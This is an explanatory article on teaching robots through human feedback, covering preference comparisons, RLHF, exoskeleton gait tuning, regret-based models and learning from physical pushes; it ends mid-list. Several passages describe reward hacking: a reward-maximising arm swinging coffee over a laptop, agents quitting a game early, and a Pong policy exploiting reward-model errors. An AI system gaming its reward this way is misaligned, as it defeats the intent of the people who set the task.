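# Teaching robots through human feedback instead of direct control

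## What does it mean to teach a robot by feedback instead of steering it?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods in which a robot acts on its own, a person reacts to what it did, and a learning algorithm uses the reaction to change how the robot acts next time. The reaction can be a choice between two attempts, a push on the arm, a word of praise or a spoken correction. The usual alternative is teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls the robot's motion remotely, typically through a joystick, a second arm whose movements the robot mirrors, or a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers.

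An operator who steers a robot arm around an obstacle controls only that movement and will have to steer the arm again next time. Feedback methods aim to change the rule that produces the arm's movements, so that the effect lasts after the person stops giving feedback. Steering can also be used for teaching, because engineers can record a steered movement and train the robot on the recording.

### An arm, a cup of coffee and a laptop

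Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, and an open laptop sits in the way. Several papers use versions of this scene. *Masked IRL* (2025) puts a simulated arm, a coffee cup, a laptop and a person around one table. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. In the user study of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to an arm that was supposed to keep coffee away from electronics.

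The arm's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles) to what it does next (a small movement of each joint). Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions in all or part of an attempt, which in practice is a table of numbers. *Masked IRL* keeps only the states, with 19 numbers for each of 21 moments per run: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for where the person, the laptop and the table are.

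Take two trajectories that both deliver the cup:

| | Seconds over the laptop | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path A, straight across | 2 | 1.0 m |
| Path B, round the laptop | 0 | 1.5 m |

The two columns are *features*, measured properties of a trajectory. A *reward function* scores behaviour, and the robot tries to maximise the score. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁ × (seconds over the laptop) + w₂ × (length in metres)

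Both weights should be negative, since time over the laptop and extra distance are both bad. If each is −1, Path A scores −3.0 and Path B scores −1.5, so the arm should go round. If w₁ is only −0.1, A scores −1.2 and B still scores −1.5, so the arm should go straight over the keyboard. The two paths tie when one second over the laptop is penalized as much as 0.25 m of travel, because B avoids 2 seconds over the laptop but adds 0.5 m. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change which path scores higher, so only their ratio matters. The laptop's owner has never thought about that ratio and couldn't state it, so feedback methods try to infer it from how the owner reacts. Researchers call the result a *reward model*, a reward function learned from human feedback instead of written by hand.

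Someone still has to choose the features. If length is the only one and its weight is negative, Path A scores higher than Path B whatever the size of the weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* starts with eight candidates, including the distance to the laptop, the tilt of the cup and the distance to the fork, and prompts a language model about each in turn. The model should keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome. By that test, it should keep the distance to the laptop and probably drop the distance to the fork.

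*Reinforcement learning* uses a reward function to improve the policy by trial and error. The arm tries variations on its path, and the algorithm makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. *Imitation learning* needs no reward function. A person demonstrates Path B several times, often by teleoperation, and training adjusts the policy to copy the person's action in each situation. This can work very well, but the recording doesn't include the reason for the curve. If the laptop moves to the other side of the desk, the copied detour may pass right over it. Small copying errors can also move the arm into positions that no demonstration covered.

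### How much of the motion does the person supply?

People can influence the coffee arm in many ways besides full demonstrations. The table orders them by how much motor control the person provides.

| Form of input | What the person does | What the robot infers | How often it needs input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | Steers the arm all the way along Path B | Which action to take at each moment, if a learner uses the recording | Continuously |
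| Takeover | Lets the arm run, seizes the controls as it nears the laptop, steers clear, hands control back | The right actions for that stretch, and that the actions just before it were leading to trouble | Seconds at a time, when something goes wrong |
| Physical correction | Pushes the moving arm away from the laptop | That the pushed path is better than the planned one, so the laptop deserves more weight | A push or a few per attempt, fewer as the weights settle |
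| Comparison | Watches A and B, picks B | That a second over the laptop costs more than 0.25 m of travel | One answer per pair, over many pairs |
| Evaluative feedback | Says "good" or "bad", or gives a score | How good the latest behaviour was | Often, after single actions or whole attempts |
| Spoken guidance | Says "keep the coffee away from the laptop" | Which feature matters, or which way to move | Now and then; one sentence may cover many attempts |
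| Indirect signal | Winces as the cup passes over the keyboard | That something has probably just gone wrong | No deliberate input, but sensors must record the person |

Takeovers and pushes still involve low-level control, since a takeover is a few seconds of teleoperation and a push is the person moving the arm by hand. Both require someone who is within reach of the robot or its controls, notices the problem in time, and knows a better motion. If these methods work, the person doesn't have to control the rest of the attempt or most of the later ones. From comparisons downwards, the person supplies no motor control, so the order of the last four rows is loose. Spoken feedback can still come close to steering, as when someone says "left, left, stop".

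Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, sort feedback differently, into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Their "correction" covers verbal instructions, hands-on pushes and teleoperated fixes, since all of these indicate what the robot should have done. They also consider who starts the exchange. The person normally decides when to push, whereas a robot that learns from comparisons can choose a pair and ask the person to compare them. This affects the person's workload, because someone who may have to push the robot must keep watching it, while a robot that asks can wait for a convenient moment.

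Untrained people seem to use similar categories, with one addition. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) groups people's intuitive teaching signals into five clusters. Four are judging the robot's behaviour, adjusting it, showing the target behaviour, and giving facts about the task or surroundings. The addition is deliberately holding back, either to foster the robot's independence or to test whether it has learned. Holding back is a problem for any algorithm that treats silence as approval.

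### Why not write the reward, or keep steering?

Writing the reward by hand is harder than the coffee example suggests. The two-feature sum with weights of −1 ranks A and B correctly, but a reinforcement learning algorithm's best policy under it is to leave the cup where it is, since zero seconds and zero metres give a score of 0. If the designer adds a large bonus for delivery, a straight dash that crosses the laptop in 0.2 seconds scores −1.2 plus the bonus, which beats Path B's −1.5 plus the bonus. The arm then swings hot coffee over the keyboard at ten times the original speed. The designer can keep patching the reward by adding a feature for speed, then one for tilt, and so on. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call such exploits reward hacking and cite agents that pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal,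 or quit a game early to avoid losing points. A reward model learned from feedback can have exploitable flaws too. With feedback, though, a person who sees the dash can object to it, and the objection becomes new training data.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), sixty participants hand-tuned a reward function for a robot arm by setting its weights with sliders. The function had only four features: the distances from the robot's hand to a person's torso, the person's head, a vase and the table. Participants could also see the trajectory they were supposed to reproduce, which the owner of a new robot wouldn't have.

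Demonstrations avoid the weights but require a lot of labour. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes data collectors who repeatedly fold clothes, make beds and label parcels, some of them using a VR headset and a real robot, for a headline wage of 120 yuan a day. Some find the job cool, and some leave within a month.

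Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) reports a test in which a cheap robot arm had to pick up an object among distractors and put it down elsewhere. A policy that learned from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Giving a hundred short demonstrations takes perhaps an afternoon, which is manageable for one task. The work adds up when every new task, and every customer who wants the task done differently, needs another afternoon.

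Demonstrations have other problems besides their cost. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a robot that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, that several different reward functions can explain the same demonstration, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) adds that some people can't demonstrate at all, such as rehabilitation patients, who can compare two movements that they could never perform. The same survey cautions against assuming too quickly that feedback saves effort, because a demonstration takes a person's time, a comparison takes attention, and a simulated trial takes neither. It estimates that learning from demonstrations or feedback typically takes between a hundred and ten thousand labelled comparisons or trajectories,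 so even picking the better of two movements is a long job at the upper end.

### Supervising instead of steering

Continuous control also ties one person to one robot. Long before robots could learn much, engineers addressed this problem with supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while the machine works out the movements. The idea came from spaceflight. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers an arm there has to move a little, stop, and wait to see what happened. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that makes limited decisions under supervision from home base. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to underwater vehicles. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes a supervisor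 who sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and suggestions and gets back reports of progress and difficulties. Sheridan also notes that one supervisory station can supervise many robots.

Much of today's practice lies between the extremes. In semi-autonomous systems, the person and the machine either share control, acting together on the same motion, or trade control, taking turns as in a takeover. Research on these systems still relies heavily on manual input. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 by input method. They found 54 with direct controls such as joysticks and 44 with haptic devices, which let the operator feel forces, but only 4 with language and 2 with implicit cues.

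Supervisory control does not by itself involve learning. A supervisor who tells the coffee arm to go round the laptop may have to repeat the order every morning. Baraka and colleagues want the robot to remember the order, and they call this research area human-interactive robot learning. They set four conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction, the person's behaviour influences the robot's, and the robot's behaviour influences what the person does next. The last condition would probably exclude someone who labels a fixed batch of old video clips, even though the labels could train the same reward model.

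The paper argues that people can help a robot learn by supplying knowledge it would otherwise need many trials to find, guiding its exploration away from accidents, and telling it what they like. It is a position paper that came out of three workshops and reports no experiment of its own. It also raises the concern that the search for a general-purpose robot, trained in advance on massive datasets, will push interactive learning aside.

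One of its arguments is that a robot collects data too slowly. Language models learn from trillions of samples, and a robot that records 30 samples a second would need over 1,000 years to collect a trillion. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the largest language models at tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments they read), which would take the robot more than 10,000 years to match. These figures assume a single robot, though, and they count a camera frame as equal to a token, which it is not. Ten thousand robots running day and night would collect ten trillion samples in about a year. Baraka and colleagues grant that a large enough fleet may eventually collect enough data, but reply that the first robots must work without it.

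The argument from preferences seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much data anyone collects. No dataset gathered in advance records how far the owner of this desk wants the coffee kept from the laptop. The owner has to tell the robot somehow, and Baraka and colleagues warn that real owners get tired, make mistakes and contradict themselves.

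## How does a robot learn from choices between two behaviours?

The owner of the desk watches the arm carry the coffee along Path A, then along Path B, and picks B. This comparison gives the robot no motion to copy and no score to maximise. To get from the choice to a reward function, the learning algorithm needs a model of how people choose. Most researchers use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

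P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

R is the reward function the algorithm is meant to recover, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the two paths earn the same reward, the person picks each of them half the time. As B's lead grows, the probability of picking B climbs towards 1 without reaching it. The model thus allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two rewards are close. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

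### What one choice of Path B is worth

Suppose the algorithm considers only two hypotheses about the owner. If the weights are (−1, −1), the owner thinks a second over the laptop is as bad as a metre of travel. If they are (0, −1), the owner doesn't care about the laptop and just wants a short path.

With weights (−1, −1), Path A scores −3.0 and Path B scores −1.5, so the owner should pick B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. With weights (0, −1), the scores are −1.0 and −1.5, and the probability of picking B falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.38.

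The owner picks B. If the algorithm started at even odds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the laptop matters to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.38) = 0.68. A second choice of B raises it to 0.82. If the owner then picks A, perhaps by accident, it falls to 0.58. No single answer is decisive, which is sensible when people contradict themselves.

Real systems do this over thousands of candidate weights, or train a neural network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The overall size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights describe a person who chooses more consistently. Under (−10, −10), the owner should pick B more than 999,999 times in a million.

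### Choosing what to ask

A robot learns much more from some pairs than from others, so it helps to choose them carefully. In 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this, now known as volume removal. The robot starts with some degree of belief in every possible setting of the weights, and each answer reduces its belief in the settings that made that answer unlikely. It asks the question that it expects to remove the most belief in total.

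This measure has an odd flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this measure. A person who sees two identical trajectories picks at random, so the robot halves its belief in every setting of the weights. This removes a lot of belief, but the robot learns nothing because every setting loses the same proportion.

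Their alternative, information gain, is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights. The result, in bits, is how much the robot can expect to learn from the answer. Two more paths show how the two approaches differ. Path C spends 4 seconds over the laptop and is 1 metre long, while Path D avoids the laptop but is 3 metres long.

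| Question | Chance of picking the second path if the laptop matters | Chance if it doesn't | Expected belief removed | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A or B? | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.15 bits |
| C or D? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless question as high a score as the best one, and a higher score than the original choice between A and B. Information gain ranks the choice between C and D first, and that choice is also easy because either kind of owner will have a clear favourite. Information gain has no separate term for easiness, but a question the person can only answer by guessing scores low because the robot can't learn much from the answer.

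Volume removal did work in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search procedure, which tends to get stuck on reasonable questions before it finds the useless ones. The method still produced questions that were hard to answer, much like choosing between a robot that reaches at 4.9 metres per second and one that reaches at 5.1.

They tested both methods with 15 people on a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and with 12 people on a physical Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. In each experiment, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also saw the behaviour each method had learned and preferred the information-gain version. Participants had ranked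 the features by importance beforehand to keep their answers consistent, so ordinary users may well be less consistent.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer sets how much information a question must provide to justify the person's time, the robot should stop once no remaining question would provide enough. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports a tenfold overall improvement in data efficiency over earlier methods such as volume removal. This approach depends on a roughly accurate model of human choice, because the robot uses that model to work out which questions are easy to answer.

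### Exoskeletons: comfort without a formula

A lower-body exoskeleton is a robot that moves its wearer's legs. The wearer can't demonstrate a better gait, because the robot does the walking, and engineers have no formula for comfort. But the wearer can say whether one walk felt better than the one before.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tried this with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints for people with impaired mobility. Three able-bodied volunteers each walked 20 trials. The algorithm chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, and after each trial the volunteer compared the gait with the previous one. Volunteers could also ask for a longer or shorter step.

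The method differs from Bıyık's because the wearer has to try every gait being compared. It estimates how comfortable each step length is, assuming that similar lengths feel similar. Before each trial, it randomly draws one comfort curve that is plausible given the feedback so far, then tests the most comfortable gait on that curve. As feedback accumulates, the trials cluster around gaits the wearer likes, and the algorithm uses few trials to learn exactly how bad the others are.

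Five trials were enough to narrow the search to a fairly small range. After 20 trials, each volunteer walked with the step lengths that the algorithm rated best, average and worst. They tried them in random order, without being told the algorithm's ratings, and then ranked them. All three volunteers' rankings matched the algorithm's, which would happen by chance about once in 216 times. One volunteer repeated the procedure with two features at once, first step length and step duration, then step length and step width. The blind rankings again matched the algorithm's.

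Three able-bodied people are a small sample for a device meant for people who have trouble walking, and telling the best gait from the worst is not a demanding test. It is still impressive that 20 short walks were enough. The team also measured how much energy the volunteers burned, which many exoskeleton researchers try to minimise. Energy use gave no indication of which gaits the volunteers preferred, since the wearer doesn't have to make any effort.

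Tucker, Cheng and colleagues extended the search to many gait parameters by exploring one line through the space of possible gaits at a time (*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, 2020). They found that preferences tracked objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, though individual wearers differed. *POLAR* (2022) describes using comparisons to tune the gaits of a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis, which an engineer would otherwise adjust by hand. Researchers still use the approach, for instance in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

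### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The coffee example has two features, and the exoskeleton trials varied one or two. Nobody has a good list of features for a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dropped the list and trained a neural network to score behaviour directly from what the agent observed and did. Three processes ran at the same time:

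1. The policy acted in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the network currently predicted.
2. The system cut clips of one to two seconds out of the resulting trajectories and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the better one, called them equal, or said that they couldn't compare them.
3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the predicted rewards summed over each clip.

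The updated reward model went back to the first process, which produced new behaviour, new clips and new questions.

People who have judged hundreds of clips sometimes err even when one clip is much better than the other. Bradley-Terry implies that they almost never would, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This substitute for information gain takes less computation, but on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

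On eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 human answers per task worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward function. Each human result came from a single training run, so small differences mean little. People took three to five seconds over a typical answer and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. On one task, a four-legged walker, human answers worked better than the same number of computer-generated answers based on the true reward, probably because the raters had been asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint.

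The backflip had no true reward to compare the results with. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in under an hour, from which a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. Neither behaviour is easy to write as a formula, and a person would struggle to demonstrate either with a joystick.

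The timing of the questions mattered a lot. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the policy moved on to behaviour that no one had judged and exploited the reward model's errors there. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated forever.

The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of language models adopted it. But all of these experiments took place in simulators, where practice is easy to get. A physical arm can't spend hundreds of hours on trial and error while it learns from a reward model, so for robots the shortage of robot time may be worse than the shortage of labels.

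### Getting more out of each label

At the start of training, an agent moves more or less at random, so asking a person which of two movements looks more like opening a drawer wastes a question. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) first lets the agent explore by itself and rewards it for novelty. The further a situation is from the most similar ones the agent has already visited, the higher the reward. The clips that a person then compares show varied and fairly coherent movements.

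PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano's team chose learning algorithms that rely on fresh data, because the reward model keeps changing and old scores go out of date. Lee and colleagues keep everything the agent has done and rescore it each time the reward model changes, so the policy can still learn from early experience. They report better results than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

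*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The reward model learns from preferences about earlier tasks, and a few comparisons then adapt it to the new task. How many comparisons this saves depends on how similar the tasks are. Training on drawers and doors helps a reward model learn about a cupboard, but probably helps less with learning how far this owner wants coffee kept from a laptop.

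### Do people judge the result or the decision?

All of the reward-learning methods so far assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. This assumption can be badly wrong for short clips. Suppose the arm moves 0.4 metres in each of two clips. In one it heads straight for the laptop and stops at the edge, and in the other it starts along the detour. With weights of (−1, −1), both clips score −0.4 because the cup hasn't crossed the laptop in either. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but almost anyone would pick the detour.

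Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how much the choices in a clip reduce the best result still possible. When actions have predictable effects, it is

regret = best total from the clip's start − (reward during the clip + best total from the clip's end)

From the start, the arm's best option is Path B, which scores −1.5. After the 0.4 metres of detour, 1.1 metres remain, so the regret is −1.5 − (−0.4 − 1.1) = 0. Suppose that backing out from the laptop's edge and going round takes 1.3 metres. The regret is then −1.5 − (−0.4 − 1.3) = 0.2, so the person should favour the detour. Both models predict the same choice between the complete Paths A and B, because the two paths start in the same place and finish the job. The models disagree only about fragments, which are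 what most systems show to people.

Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid towards a destination worth $50 and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. The workers then compared short clips of driving. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check which model predicted the choices better. On average, a coin toss gives the person's actual choice a probability of 50%. Summed reward gave it about 54%, and regret about 57%. (These are geometric means, converted from the reported prediction losses of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.57.)

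Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model has a modest advantage. Its advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With larger sets of preferences, both models produced near-optimal driving, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. It had learned policies worse than random driving without those pairs.

They also make a mathematical objection to the summed-reward model that doesn't depend on how people behave. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choice stays the same, but the best policy can change completely. An agent that loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal should hurry. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point each time and should never arrive. Comparisons between equally long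 clips can distinguish these two reward functions under the regret model, but not under the summed-reward model, however many answers people give.

Regret also relies on a strong assumption, that people can recognise good decisions. The desk's owner can probably do this for a cup of coffee, but it is less clear that someone with no experience of walking robots can tell an efficient recovery from a stumble.

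Regret is also hard to compute, since it requires the best possible result from every situation. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way around this. The regret of a clip is the sum of its actions' advantages under the best policy, with the sign reversed. In a common version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action under the best policy is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which that policy takes it:

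advantage of an action = α × log(probability that the best policy takes it)

Here α is a constant that the designer sets according to how much randomness they want. So the algorithm can skip the reward model and put the policy's own probabilities into the choice formula. Suppose each of two clips contains one action and α is 1. If the current policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected action 0.4, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. Because the person did make that choice, training raises the preferred action's probability relative to the other's, without a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

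Contrastive Preference Learning beat a strong method that first learns a reward model on five of six simulated manipulation tasks when the policy received exact positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison. When the policy received camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks unless each clip appeared in many comparisons. Contrastive Preference Learning also trained 1.6 times as fast from images, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a computer produced the labels by following the regret model, so the experiments don't test whether people's choices follow it.

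Results with real human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109 against 89 for the same competing reward-learning method on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one for a simulated walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walker data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging decisions. They may be right, but real labellers do this kind of thing too.

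### What a single choice leaves out

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and the choice between A and B carried about 0.15. The person often knows much more than the choice conveys. Suppose one robot uses a spatula to move a slice of toast but drops it, and another delivers the toast but grabs it with its bare gripper. Choosing either robot leaves out what the person liked about the other, and two sensible people may choose differently.

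In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare the same two videos on several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene and care. A single reward model takes a video and the name of a quality and returns the video's score on that quality. The researchers train the model by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately.

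Each recorded attempt, good or bad, keeps its separate scores instead of a combined total, and the policy learns to imitate the attempt given those scores. It learns what fast but unhygienic deliveries look like, and slow but clean ones too. At run time, the operator asks for high scores on everything that matters, and can change the request without retraining the policy.

They tested this on a physical arm with four tasks, making 20 attempts with each method on each task. The most useful comparison is with single overall preferences, because that version learned its policy the same way and had a similar number of labels on three of the four tasks.

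| Task | Separate qualities | One overall preference | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting a table | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Plating toast | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Folding shorts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The cube task somewhat favours the method, because it tests whether an operator can redirect the policy to a different bowl, which a single overall preference cannot allow. Without that task, the averages are 0.73, 0.39 and 0.40, which is still a large gap. The scores were much closer on a simulated task of putting two objects away in order, at 0.84 against 0.79, a difference within the margin of error.

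In another simulated task, the training data contained fast and slow demonstrations of putting a nut on the left peg but only slow ones for the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, a combination absent from the data, the policy took about 253 steps, while the versions that learned from overall preferences took more than 390.

Each of these detailed labels took only a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because most of the work is watching the videos. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and gave about five labels per pair, so each pair probably took two to three times as long as one overall verdict. Their 41 different names for what they were judging fell into six groups. As the robot got better at folding shorts, people shifted from judging whether each fold happened at all to judging wrinkles and alignment.

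The method has limits. Three of the four physical tasks began with between 100 and 148 demonstrations, so comparisons improved on teleoperation there but did not replace it. An operator has to choose which scores to ask for, and asking for too much can push the policy beyond anything in its data. On every physical task except plating toast, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance, so only the toast experiment tested whether people can supply useful qualities themselves.

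## What does a robot learn when someone pushes its arm?

People can compare two attempts only after watching both. Someone who sees the robot moving a full cup toward their laptop is more likely to reach out and push the arm away. Impedance control, the most common way of controlling an arm near people, already allows for this. It makes the arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned path, so the arm yields to a push and swings back when the person lets go. This is fairly safe, but the person has to hold the cup clear until it has passed the laptop.

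A conventional controller treats a push as a disturbance, like an accidental bump. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that this discards information, because people often push a robot on purpose to correct what it is doing. The robot planned the best path under its reward function, so if the path needs correcting, the reward function probably does too. The push is therefore evidence about the right weights for the reward function, and the robot can use it immediately to change the rest of the movement.

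### A slightly better path is enough

In coactive learning, an earlier method that also uses corrections, the robot proposes a trajectory, the person responds with a better one, and the robot adjusts its scoring of trajectories to favour the improvement. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied this to robot arms doing grocery checkout tasks. The person's trajectory only has to be slightly better than the robot's, which helps because few people can work out the best possible motion for an arm with many joints. Even so, the theoretical guarantee on how fast the robot's shortfall shrinks has the same long-run rate as for methods that need optimal demonstrations.

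*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) describes a version for the two-armed robots PR2 and Baxter. The robot's early trajectories could be far from what the user wanted, so users watched them in a simulator before any real arm moved. One way to give feedback was to click on a better trajectory among the three the robot ranked highest. With a carton of eggs, a better trajectory might keep the carton upright and close to the table.

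Coactive learning improves the robot's next attempt, but Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to correct its current attempt while the person's hand was still on the arm.

### From a push to new weights

A push is a force at one moment, not a path. The robot therefore estimates the path the person has in mind by bending its own plan. It shifts the point where the push occurred in the direction of the force and drags the neighbouring points along, while the two ends stay fixed, as with a stretched elastic band. It then measures the features of both paths and updates its weights:

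w ← w + α × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

Here w is the list of weights and α sets how far one push can move them. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and follows it. The cycle repeats for as long as the person keeps pushing.

The formula comes from a model of people much like the one behind comparisons. It assumes that people push towards paths with a higher reward but dislike effort, so they rarely push the arm far from its plan. The new weights are those that maximise

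(reward of corrected path − reward of original path) − (size of the change in the weights)² / 2α

The first part favours weights that would make the push sensible, and the second keeps them close to their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The person's effort doesn't appear in it because that effort doesn't depend on the weights.

Suppose the arm starts with weights of (0, −1), so it ignores the laptop and plans Path A, which spends 2 seconds over the laptop and covers 1 metre. The owner's push bends the plan into Path B, which spends 0 seconds over the laptop and covers 1.5 metres. The features change by (−2, +0.5). With α = 0.5, the weights change by (−1, +0.25) and become (−1, −0.75).

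| | Laptop weight | Length weight | Score of Path A | Score of Path B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the push | 0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| After updating both weights | −1 | −0.75 | −2.75 | −1.125 |
| After updating only the laptop weight | −1 | −1 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The robot now ranks B above A and will finish the detour without help. A much weaker push would have been enough. If the owner had cut the time over the laptop by only half a second and added 5 centimetres, the weights would have become (−0.25, −0.975), and B would still have narrowly beaten A.

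*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared a robot that learned weights from corrections with one that only bent its path, in a simulation with a cup and a laptop. The robot that learned weights was avoiding the laptop after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person. Learned weights also apply elsewhere, so the robot can avoid a second laptop further along.

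The method takes shortcuts so that the arm can respond in real time. It keeps a single best guess about the weights instead of a probability for every possible setting, and it never moves the arm just to learn more. In a simulation simple enough for a fuller calculation, Losey and colleagues found that a robot using the shortcuts did slightly worse than one using the fuller calculation, but far better than one that learned nothing.

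### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint JACO2 arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, and in each one a wrong starting weight made it tilt the cup, hold it too high above the table, or carry it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control.

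People pushed the learning robot with less total force and for less time, and its path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). On seven-point scales where higher is better, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding the task, against 1.7 for the other robot, and 5.1 against 1.25 for how little effort it took. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it would "seem to fall into another mode".

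The comparison was easy to win, since a robot that always returns to the wrong path will need more pushing. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, so it never had to determine which aspect of the task a push was meant to correct. All ten participants had technical backgrounds.

### Which weight did the person mean to change?

In the coffee example, the push also changed the length weight, from −1 to −0.75. The owner wanted the cup away from the laptop and probably did not mean to reduce the penalty on distance. The robot will now accept a detour of 1.33 metres to avoid one second over the laptop, whereas equal weights would have allowed only 1 metre. These side effects add up, so four corrections that each lengthen the path by half a metre would raise the length weight from −1 to 0, and distance would no longer affect the robot's choice of path.

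In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed updating only one weight per push, the one whose feature changed most. The time over the laptop changed by 2 and the length by 0.5, so the robot updates only the laptop weight, and the new weights are (−1, −1). The rule depends on the units. If length were measured in centimetres, it would have changed by 50, and the robot would have updated the wrong weight. The researchers therefore rescale the features to be equally sensitive.

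Losey and colleagues studied this rule with 12 people in two tasks. The arm carried a cup too high in one, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other.

- When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones.
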